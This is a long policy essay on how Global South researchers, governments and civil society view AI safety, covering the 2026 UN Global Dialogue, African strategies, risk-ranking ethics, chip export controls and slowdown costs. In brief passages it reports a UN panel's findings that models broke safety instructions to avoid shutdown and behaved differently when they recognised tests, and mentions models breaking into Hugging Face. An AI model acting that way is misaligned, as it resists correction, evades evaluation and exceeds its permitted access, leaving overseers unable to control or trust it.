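The section on manipulation has the weakest support. Someone who tells a pollster that she trusts AI may only mean that it has been useful to her, which doesn't show that a chatbot could manipulate her. The paper also infers that less educated people will be easier to manipulate from studies of who believes misinformation, but believing misinformation isn't quite the same as being easy to manipulate. The argument about dictatorship is much stronger because it rests on what governments have already done with the tools they had. It also lends some support to the possibility of a permanent unjust order, which would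 count as existential under Bostrom's definition.

On extinction, Abungu and colleagues write that mass deaths in the South would be particularly unjust if the cause were a technology that Northern countries had developed and mainly benefited from. The decolonial argument against taking people's data without their consent therefore also supports preparing for catastrophe, because risking their lives without their consent is surely worse.

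They also say that extinction would conflict with the care for future generations found in the traditions of many Southern communities. They cite only a 1955 work by the anthropologist Isaac Schapera on communities in southern Africa, so the claim needs more evidence. But it suggests a reason to fear extinction that doesn't depend on Bostrom's calculations about future lives. Whyte's practice of asking what one's descendants would think suggests another.

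The paper advises Southern governments to act while companies are still developing these systems. If a government tried to block a dangerous model later, its citizens might still reach it through private networks, and the data centres running it might be abroad. The paper therefore recommends that these governments appoint expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, write its risks into national policy, and form coalitions to pressure AI companies and Western states.

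Abungu and his co-authors doubt that regulators in the Global South could cope alone, and knew of none that had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society. They were probably too pessimistic, since Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI.

### An African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) was written later by a larger group of 25 researchers, most of them at African institutions. The group includes Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan, a co-author of the 2023 paper. They define AI safety broadly enough to cover social, environmental and existential harm, and they sort the risks Africa faces into three categories.

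Malicious use, the longest category, includes police use of facial recognition in Uganda, false audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, hate speech during Ethiopia's war in Tigray, cloned voices in mobile-money scams, and sexual deepfakes of women. It also includes dependence on Chinese and American cloud companies, which could give outsiders access to sensitive information. Malfunction covers models that fail in African settings because they were trained on European and American data. Systemic risks include lost outsourcing jobs, carbon emissions, and electronic waste, such as the estimated 15,000 tons that reach one dump in Accra.

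The phrase "loss of control" appears in one of the agenda's headings, but the text below it is about drones, mercenaries, and armed groups that might capture military equipment or use AI for propaganda. The agenda doesn't discuss a model that resists its developers. It distinguishes immediate risks from remote and possibly catastrophic ones, then deals almost entirely with the immediate kind. The agenda shows that African researchers want to use the term "AI safety" for their own purposes, but it is much weaker evidence that they share the fear of machine takeover.

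Its picture of what governments have done is bleak. An index of responsible AI found evidence of any work on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, and that count includes work by private groups. The data ended in November 2023, so the number is probably higher now. When Segun and his co-authors wrote, no African country had an AI safety institute, although Kenya had joined the international network of such institutes. They propose five steps:

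- Base AI policy on human rights, with most protection for the people likeliest to suffer harm.
- Set up an African AI Safety Institute.
- Teach the public about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers.
- Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
- Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, which would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members.

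Setting up the institute would be the most useful step for someone worried about catastrophe. It would test models made in Africa and seek enough computing power to test frontier models. By the paper's figures, Africa has less than one percent of the world's supercomputers, so the institute would have to borrow computing power, perhaps from the companies whose models it would test.

The early warning system is riskier than Segun and colleagues acknowledge. It would scan social media, messages and radio in many languages and flag inflammatory stories in real time. Earlier in the paper, they say that many African leaders have little record of tolerating opposition. Such leaders could use the same system to find their critics, and the paper doesn't explain who would prevent this.

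### Whether a disaster would hit poor countries harder

One argument for preparation is that the same global disaster would do more damage in a poor country than in a rich one, because the poor country has weaker hospitals, cyber defences and safety nets. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the two countries face the same hazard but differ greatly in vulnerability. An engineered virus might reach Malawi and Norway in the same week, but Norway's government could pay people to stay at home for much longer.

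The CIGI paper supports part of this argument. Its evidence is mostly about weak institutions, recurring wars and trust in technology, with little on hospitals or welfare. Covid-19 is a rough test of the argument, with mixed results. At the end of 2021 only about a tenth of Africans were fully vaccinated, while most people in rich countries were, so poorer countries waited longer for protection. Peru recorded the highest death rate of any country. Yet many African countries recorded far fewer deaths per person than Britain or the United States, partly because they failed to record many deaths and partly because their populations are young. Those young populations would be more vulnerable to a virus that killed young people.

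The evidence on cyber defences is also thin. Segun and his co-authors report that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, but the figure doesn't show how many did damage. Poverty can even protect people from some failures. A farmer who sells her maize for cash loses little if the banks' computers stop working, whereas a Nairobi shopkeeper who takes most of his payments by phone could lose most of that day's income. As countries connect more of their hospitals, banks and power grids to the internet, more people will be in the shopkeeper's position.

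The argument that poorer countries have weaker defences applies only to disasters that leave survivors. If AI killed everyone, a Malawian would have as much to fear as a Norwegian, however many hospital beds each country had. The argument also doesn't imply that a poor country should spend its own money on testing frontier models. Better disease monitoring and more nurses would help against both an engineered virus and existing diseases such as cholera.

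### Northern money and Northern words

A decolonial critic could reply that these researchers speak for a Northern field, even if they come from the South. Northern institutions fund much of the field, train many of its researchers, and supply its vocabulary.

There is evidence for this. When the CIGI paper appeared, Abungu was a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and two of his co-authors had posts at Harvard and at an AI governance centre in Oxford. CIGI has received money from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie. A footnote in the 2023 paper calls Open Philanthropy "by far the leading grant maker in the space", but this describes the field, not the paper's own funding. The same paper takes its definition of a global catastrophic risk from a book that Bostrom co-edited. Even the African agenda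 borrows its three categories from the International AI Safety Report, which it calls the gold standard, and acknowledges that diaspora experts and non-state groups do much of the work.

The critics also have ties to Northern institutions. When they wrote their critiques, Mohamed and Isaac were at DeepMind, Crawford was at Microsoft and Png was at Oxford. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with grants from American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. The idea of coloniality came from Peru, but American universities did much to spread it in English. If Northern money and training are enough to discredit Abungu, they also discredit much of the case against the existential risk framing.

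Anyone can check whether India could inspect a data centre, or whether RLHF would become much more expensive if labellers earned more, regardless of who funded the person asking. A researcher's funding matters more when the researcher claims to know what Africans want. An institute can't settle that by consulting its own staff, whether its grants are for AI safety or social justice.

In *Could AI threaten humanity?*, a September 2026 article for the African technology site TechCabal, Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans whether AI could become a threat to humanity, "potentially even to the point of killing us all". Eight people are too few to show how common any opinion is. The question also combines a general threat with extinction, so a yes could refer to either. But it does mention extinction directly, which many surveys about AI do not.

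Funders can also shape a field without changing anyone's mind, because they choose whom to hire. If all the grants for AI research in Nairobi came from people who feared extinction, most of the researchers hired there would probably already share that fear, and all of them could be sincere. Foundations that care mainly about inequality would have the same effect in the other direction. Ten papers that agree are therefore weaker evidence if one donor paid for all of them, whichever side they support.

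The papers' recommendations are better evidence of a Northern outlook than their authors' affiliations. The 2023 paper opens with a quotation warning that a "single loophole, weak link, or rogue defector" could ruin global AI governance, and it treats Southern countries partly as possible weak links. To give poor governments a reason to tax an industry that brings them jobs, it suggests that aid and loans could depend on their doing so. This gives critics a very strong example of coloniality in AI safety, because it resembles the conditions that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank set in the 1980s and 1990s, when they made many African governments cut spending and sell state companies in return for loans. Many people there still resent those conditions.

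The CIGI paper drops that idea and proposes that Southern states form coalitions and put pressure on the companies and governments of the North. Abungu was also a lead author of this paper, and he was at Cambridge when he worked on both, so readers could not have predicted from his affiliation which of the two proposals to expect.

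## What Southern governments and civil society ask of global AI governance

The G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has more than 130 members and already includes nearly all the states that Abungu and his co-authors want to see in coalitions. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the bloc asked mainly for money, training and technology. Southern civil society groups and some delegates who spoke for their own countries wanted other things.

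### Two days in Geneva

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments promised to hold the Dialogue, and the General Assembly set it up the following year. The United Nations (2026) describes it as a place where governments and others can discuss cooperation and share what has worked. It can't pass binding rules. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

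Accounts of the attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and delegations from more than 170 countries.

In April the G77 praised the organisers' plan to avoid simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are small. But the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts the discussion of safety at the same time as the one on human rights, on the second morning. The discussions of AI's social effects and of the gap between rich and poor countries also clashed with each other, so a country that sent one expert had to miss half of the main discussions.

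The Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### What the scientific panel found

The Assembly also created a panel of 40 scientists and other experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Eight members are listed under African countries. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, helped write the African agenda for AI safety. The list doesn't show where members work, and Adji Bousso Dieng, who is listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton.

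The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how they would behave afterwards. The executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" but does not mention extinction. Ressa came closer at the launch, when she said that the risks to "our species" were too high, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. Bengio, the better-known advocate of the extinction warnings, spoke only of catastrophic harm.

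The panel gives at least as much space to inequality. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It also reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local crimes, such as a mobile-money scam in East Africa. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 Southern countries have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes.

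For loss of control, the report's panel relies heavily on laboratory tests, which show that a model can misbehave but not how often it will do so in ordinary use. For unequal harm, the panel has some counts, such as the one of deepfakes, but infers much of the rest from weak defences and dependence on foreign software. It admits that economic studies mostly cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The panel can therefore conclude that the South is more exposed, but it can't estimate how much more.

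The panel also writes that most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. If developers can't guarantee that they control a model, a government that can't test it has to take their word that it is safe.

### "First and foremost, a development issue"

Uruguay spoke for the bloc in Geneva. G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and makes four requests:

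- permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres, instead of isolated training courses
- voluntary funding to pay for this
- a Dialogue that helps countries find partners and expertise as well as exchange views
- better coordination between UN bodies.

The statement argues that AI can help farmers, teachers and nurses only where there are already electricity, data and skilled people, so countries without them will fall further behind. It also endorses human oversight and safeguards against bias, but says that poorer countries need practical help to apply these principles. It doesn't mention loss of control.

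The July statement is also milder than the bloc's earlier requests. In April, during the preparations, another *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asked for the Dialogue to discuss data centres' energy and water use, minerals from the Global South, AI's effect on jobs, and sanctions that keep countries from developing AI. The July statement doesn't mention water, minerals, jobs or sanctions, and only briefly calls for "environmentally responsible" AI. A short speech has to leave things out, but a bloc that includes mineral exporters, countries courting data centres and China can probably agree on training more easily than on who is exploiting whom. The statement criticises the high concentration of AI capabilities but doesn't mention that China is one of the two countries where they are concentrated.

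The South Centre is a Geneva think tank run by developing countries. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for a Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer, and a real say for poorer countries in setting safety standards. It also calls on governments to treat training data as a "sovereign resource", so that countries control how others mine their data and receive a share of the proceeds. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), which a South Centre staff member wrote in a personal capacity, asks the panel to work out how much value AI companies extract from Southern data.

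Such a figure would be useful because most theories of data colonialism lack one. But calling data sovereign gives the state control over it, whereas the Indigenous Data Sovereignty movement wants communities to have that control.

The other difficulty is that the proposed funding is small compared with what the largest companies spend. In a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, the UN secretary-general called for $3 billion to build AI capacity. The panel's report projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026, or about $3 billion every day and a half. The fund could train regulators and buy some shared computing time, but it couldn't enable Senegal to compete with Google.

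### An end to "AI extractivism"

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, issued a joint statement before the meeting. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the networks think AI has strengthened "the neocolonial structures of development". They cite badly paid annotation work and the use of the South's minerals, land, energy and water, and they demand an end to "AI extractivism". They also use the term for damage to democracy and human rights, and for public services that discriminate against marginalized people.

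Their proposals go well beyond training and funds:

- a worldwide moratorium on selling or using high-risk systems, among them remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons
- a binding UN treaty on companies' human rights abuses, with provisions for AI
- a global minimum standard for decent work
- rights for communities over the use and reuse of their data
- a public computing facility, in which a central hub would coordinate research centres that researchers from developing countries could use.

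They also want rich countries to carry heavier obligations than poor ones, an idea familiar from climate treaties.

The civil society networks and the G77 agree that too few countries have computing power, but they differ over whom to restrain. The moratorium would bind Southern governments as well as foreign companies, because police and intelligence agencies buy facial recognition and spyware. In its statement, the G77 stresses national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning each government's freedom to choose its own rules. Governments that use cameras to track their opponents would have good reason to prefer that freedom.

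After the meeting, the two networks joined three other coalitions, not all of them Southern, in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The report asks governments to treat AI as "a fundamental human rights issue rather than solely a developmental one", which seems to be a response to the G77. It also says women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented in Geneva and asks the organisers to help Southern participants get visas.

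The systems that the coalitions want banned or suspended include any that would significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a danger that AI companies' safety frameworks also cover. The coalitions also say that the risk of harm rises as AI agents act more independently. So some of the groups that speak of neocolonialism also want limits on dangerous capabilities, though their argument is based on human rights law and doesn't depend on Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

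### Who writes the safety standards

Some Southern delegates addressed safety directly. In Orembo's account of the safety session, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that concentrated infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence about AI's risks.

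The minister's point explains how the other two problems persist. Whoever owns the computers runs most of the tests, usually in English and for the dangers they already expect. If nobody tests a model in Urdu, its failures in that language never enter the evidence, and the next standard omits them too. Orembo distinguishes model risk from deployment risk to make a similar complaint about what the tests cover.

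Companies control more of the evidence than Northern governments do. The scientific panel found that developers largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up. Pakistan's government has less access than Britain's, but neither can check everything AI companies tell it.

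All three objections, as Orembo gives them, are compatible with the view that a model could escape control. A delegate who feared that might object most strongly, since a country that took no part in the tests would learn of a failure late. But the session left little room for such worries. Its subject was interoperability, or how to make different national rules work together, and Orembo writes that most Southern governments argued about power and capacity.

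### Capacity or safety first

The organisers also asked for written views and received more than 1,500 submissions in the six months before the meeting. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

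The ITU divides the submissions by type of sender, and its summary doesn't separate Northern from Southern governments, so it can't be used to show that poor countries want computers while rich ones worry about extinction. It's also unclear from the summary what the senders meant by "safety". A children's charity worried about deepfakes and a laboratory worried about rogue agents could both have ranked it first. The senders also chose to take part, so the ranking doesn't measure public opinion in any country.

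The American government didn't press the existential risk framing in Geneva either. Tanner and colleagues report that its representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's speaker warned against a race to the bottom.

The co-chairs' summary reflects the governments' ranking more than the other groups'. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw agreement emerging:

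1. AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills decide who benefits, so poorer countries need investment and technology.
3. Human rights matter at every stage of AI's life, especially the protection of children.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The list omits loss of control, mining and annotation work. The G77 got most of its themes included, but the list gives no figure for how much anyone would pay.

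### From a safety summit to an impact summit

The separate series of AI summits had already moved the same way. Britain named the first, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit and focused it on existential risk. France named its 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. In February 2026 India held the AI Impact Summit, the first of the main summits in a Southern country, under the motto "People, Planet and Progress". Only one of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The other groups' topics included skills, social inclusion, science, economic growth and access to computing power.

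The New Delhi summit was a setback for people who want the summit series to address extinction, but it did not clearly help critics of extraction. An agenda about impact can leave out annotators' wages as easily as one about superintelligence. Before the summit, Karen Hao warned against selling a country as "data rich", and her warning applies to the kind of deal that investors and ministers go to summits to make.

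Civil society groups used the summit to prepare for Geneva. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) mentions that one multinational network made submissions to the Dialogue during and after the summit.

### What African governments say at home

Governments may ask the UN for training and money because the UN can help provide them, while it can't retrain OpenAI's models. What governments tell their own citizens is a better test of their priorities, and *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) offers some evidence on this from Africa.

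They collected 35 speeches, press releases and other statements made by ten African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also read national AI strategies and policy frameworks. The results cover thirteen countries and the African Union, though the introduction says twelve countries. They rated each strategy for its tone, its emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and risk, and how specific it was about carrying out its plans. They then sorted the public statements into three types. "Development champions" focus mostly on growth, "governance advocates" emphasise regulation and ethics, and "strategic balancers" do a fair amount of both.

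All fourteen strategies scored high on development. The ratings for safety varied much more.

| Country or body | Safety in the strategy | Safety in public statements | Type of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
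| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Uganda | Not rated | Low | Development champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not rated | Not rated |

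Ethiopia shows why it helps to look at both strategies and public statements. Its strategy deals with risk in some detail, but its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, told the public that "our slumber" worried him more than AI. Morocco, the clearest exception to the general pattern, was the only government whose statements scored below high on development. Iluobe and Selvan think it has gone further than any other African government in stressing the risks of advanced AI.

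Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased software and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weakened democracy and systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Nearly all the safety passages they found were about proximate risks, so a high score for safety doesn't mean that a government fears losing control of AI.

The study is small, with thirty-five statements, or about three for each government or body. It leaves out some languages, and the pair report no check on whether other readers would give the same ratings. They also seem to apply their categories inconsistently. Kenya's strategy identifies data colonialism and the power of technology platforms as problems, which sound structural by their definition, yet they cite the strategy as an example of a government's concern with proximate risks. Their conclusion that structural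 risks receive "no attention at all" is therefore too strong. The emphasis on development is much harder to dispute, because it appears in every strategy.

Iluobe and Selvan, who thank attendees of an effective altruism conference for ideas, want African governments to pay more attention to structural risks. They reject the idea that safety is a luxury for rich countries, because disinformation and job losses are already happening. They also call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". That argument holds for near-term risks, but a ministry with five AI specialists still has to choose between building a crop-disease app and testing models for deception.

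### More AI on better terms

The G77's statement, the consultations and the African strategies all suggest that most governments' priority is access to AI. These governments want to do more than use chatbots. The G77 asks for the capacity to develop, adapt and govern AI. But it assumes that AI should spread, and it worries mainly that the benefits will go elsewhere.

Southern governments' position differs from the decolonial critique, even where the two share a vocabulary. A critic of extraction might oppose a data centre because of the water it uses or who would own it, while a minister might want it built in his capital, with local engineers and a share of the tax. Both would call a contract that sent all the profits to California unfair, but they would disagree about whether to sign a fair one.

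Governments are also willing to get access to AI through the United States and China, which dominate the industry. According to Tanner and colleagues, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, in June 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the difficult choice many countries face between proprietary American systems and Chinese models with open weights, which users can download, run and modify themselves.

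The governments' priority conflicts most directly with the existential risk framing over open weights. As the scientific panel explains, open weights let a country keep sensitive data at home, and the developer can't cut off access later. The South Centre wants more open-source AI for similar reasons. A health ministry in Accra, for example, may see an open model as its best protection against a foreign company changing its mind. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer has almost no way to stop misuse. Someone who fears engineered pandemics may worry that nobody can recall the model once it is released.

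The two sides could agree more easily on testing. The South Centre asks for help to build institutions that can evaluate and verify AI systems, and the G77 wants capacity building to include regulators. A laboratory in Nairobi would need computing power, skilled staff and access to a model to test it for mistakes in Swahili. It would need the same things to check whether the model deceives its testers.

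## How to rank risks, and who would bear the cost of limiting AI

A laboratory in Nairobi that could test models both for mistakes in Swahili and for deception would still have to decide which tests to run first. Governments and foundations face the same decision with larger budgets. Their choice depends partly on how likely and how bad each harm is, and partly on the rule they use to compare harms. People on both sides of the argument about extinction rarely say which rule they are using.

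### Four rules for setting priorities

One rule, the utilitarian one, is to minimize expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. The rule favors poor countries more than critics might expect, because a death in Lilongwe counts for as much as one in San Francisco and is usually much cheaper to prevent. But under this rule, it doesn't matter who caused the harm or whether the victims agreed to the risk.

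Derek Parfit described another rule in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), under which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Helping a laid-off call-centre worker in Manila would then be better than helping a banker in Zurich, even if both gained the same amount of happiness. The rule leaves open how much more the worker's gain should count.

A third approach gives priority to repairing harm and makes those responsible pay for it. In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò argues that slavery and colonialism built the present world order, and that repair means building a just one, with the heirs of past injustice bearing more of the cost. A narrower version would have each party pay only for harm it did directly. This version is easy to apply to OpenAI and the people in Nairobi who labelled text for it, but much harder for a Belgian taxpayer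 and a Congolese miner.

The last rule is about who decides. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), starts from the idea that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, and finds that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. That seems less absurd for a technology that might kill everybody than for a local planning dispute. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, makes the same argument about less extreme harms. Other countries should help design the rules because a system released in one country can spread misinformation in any other. At the Brookings webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the Māori researcher Ben Kereopa-Yorke said that Indigenous peoples know what it is like to meet a radically different technology, yet "our worldview is not requested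 nor understood".

An equal say could mean one vote per country, which would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much power as India. It could also mean one vote per person, which would give India and China together more than a third of the votes. Neither method guarantees a good decision, or one that decolonial critics would like.

### An invented choice between two programmes

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two programmes. Both are invented, and so are their effects. Programme A reduces the chance of extinction from AI, p, by one hundredth of its value, so that a 10 percent chance would become 9.9 percent. It protects all 8.2 billion people alive. Programme B is certain to save 50,000 lives in poor countries. If every life counts equally, the programmes tie when:

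8.2 billion × p × 0.01 = 50,000

p = 50,000 / 82 million = about 0.06%

If p is higher than that, A saves more lives on average. If the funder follows Parfit and counts each poor person's life five times, B is worth 250,000 weighted lives. If nothing else changes, the break-even value of p rises to 250,000 / 82 million, or about 0.3 percent, so extinction has to be five times as likely for A to be the better choice.

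But extinction would kill poor people too. Assume that 85 percent of the people A protects are poor, which is roughly the share of humanity living in low- and middle-income countries. The average weight of a life that A protects is then:

0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 1 = 4.4

The tie falls back to 250,000 / (82 million × 4.4), or about 0.07 percent. A heavier weight on the poor would hardly change this. Even a funder who counted only the poor would find the tie at about 0.072 percent.

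| How the funder counts | Value of p at which A and B tie |
|---|---|
| All lives equally | 0.061% |
| Poor lives five times, in B only | 0.30% |
| Poor lives five times, in A and B | 0.069% |
| Poor lives only | 0.072% |
| All lives equally, with a 1 in 10 chance that A works | 0.61% |
| All lives equally, with a 1 in 100 chance that A works | 6.1% |

So concern for the poor does not by itself make extinction a lower priority. The funder would rank it lower only by ignoring that most of the people who would die are poor. The example also leaves out future generations, so a critic can't refute it by rejecting Bostrom's calculations about the far future. Including those generations would lower the break-even point further.

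Other arguments can still favour B, most obviously that p may be tiny. At 0.01 percent, A would save 8,200 lives on average and B would save 50,000. Nobody has measured p, and estimates such as the departing Anthropic researcher's figure of more than 10 percent are personal judgements. But if he is right, A would save on average more than 160 times as many lives as B.

A funder can also doubt that a project to reduce extinction risk would work, and this may be the better objection to many real projects. People know how to distribute mosquito nets and can count the results, but nobody can yet observe a fall in the chance of extinction from 10 to 9.9 percent. Safety work can even backfire. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came partly from researchers worried about losing control of AI, and it helped to turn language models into products that companies now race to improve. If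 a project is as likely to raise the risk of extinction as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however large the risk is.

A duty of repair can override this comparison. If the funder put the 50,000 people in danger, it owes them B, just as a man who has crashed into his neighbour's car can't give the repair money to a better cause. But a company that builds dangerous models also has a duty to everyone it endangers. It can't fund safety research instead of compensating its annotators, and compensating them doesn't entitle it to keep endangering everyone. A foundation that did neither kind of harm owes no repair, so this duty gives it little guidance.

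Some philosophers would also object to adding up very small benefits. At the tie, A improves each person's chance of survival by about six in a million, while B saves each of its beneficiaries from certain death. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time would choose B. This objection is serious, but it would be just as strong if B's beneficiaries lived in a rich country.

### Who may buy the chips

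Reducing p may require limits on AI development, which would have downsides. Most proposals base the limits on computing power, or compute, because chips are easier to count than ideas. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk sets its threshold at 10^26.

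Thresholds this high mostly don't affect developers in poorer countries. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027, which few developers in the Global South could afford. But as training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute, so a fixed threshold may miss dangerous models. If a government lowers the threshold in response, the rules will start to apply to smaller developers, including those in countries that are catching up.

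Export controls limit who can get advanced chips. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, none of them in Africa or Latin America, could buy the chips fairly freely, while countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that for the countries in between, officials would normally approve sales until a country reached its allocation and refuse them after that. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the cap at roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, with an exception for small orders. The middle tier included India, Brazil and Kenya, but also Poland and Switzerland, so the rule didn't simply separate North from South.

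The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department's export control agency, quoted by Kharon, said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". In January 2026 the agency loosened its policy on China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, approved Chinese customers could buy H200 and similar chips, and the American government would get 25 percent of the revenue.

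The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the diffusion rule and introduces two controls. One covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at about 40 percent of their top speed, 750 such chips would take roughly a year to do 10^25 operations and ten years to do 10^26, so the control covers much more than the training of frontier models. The control can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

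The other control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because American officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American company could equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company would need one. This difference in treatment is probably the clearest support so far for Kwet's claim that the United States uses its control of hardware to govern what other countries can do. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face trade penalties under the rule.

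The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that the US rule gives no reason for putting Brazil on the list. In The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026), Indonesia's digital minister says her country is nonaligned and uses the chips to raise national productivity. Analysts interviewed in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* expect some investors to delay building data centres there. Malawi and most other poor countries are not on the list, though the US government can add more countries.

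The rule's stated aim is to stop hostile governments from using AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. Those are real dangers, and keeping chips from the wrong people might reduce them. But the rule is poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because it restricts buyers in Jakarta while doing nothing to slow American companies such as OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face in July.

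### What slowing down would cost

The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI are aimed more directly at developers. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. In their October letter, scientists called for an international body that would oversee containment and slow companies down if their models failed its standards.

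A slowdown would delay some benefits as well as dangers. In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Anthony, Sharma and Noor point out that places like rural India average less than one doctor per 1,000 patients, so diagnostic software could be very valuable there. They also cite a report that image-recognition tools have saved Tanzanian smallholders $100 million by spotting pests. Tools like these don't need a frontier model, so a limit on the largest training runs would not take them away.

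Poor countries might lose benefits that only a more capable system could produce. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children. Suppose, in another invented case, that slower AI progress delayed by one year a vaccine that would prevent a tenth of those deaths. About 60,000 more people would die, which is more than programme B saves. If the slowdown also cut p by one hundredth of its value, it would still save lives on balance for any p above about 0.07 percent. But the people who died of malaria would have had no part in building the dangerous models, and probably none in the decision to slow down. The rule of an equal say would require at least asking their governments, and the repair rule would require someone to pay for more mosquito nets in the meantime.

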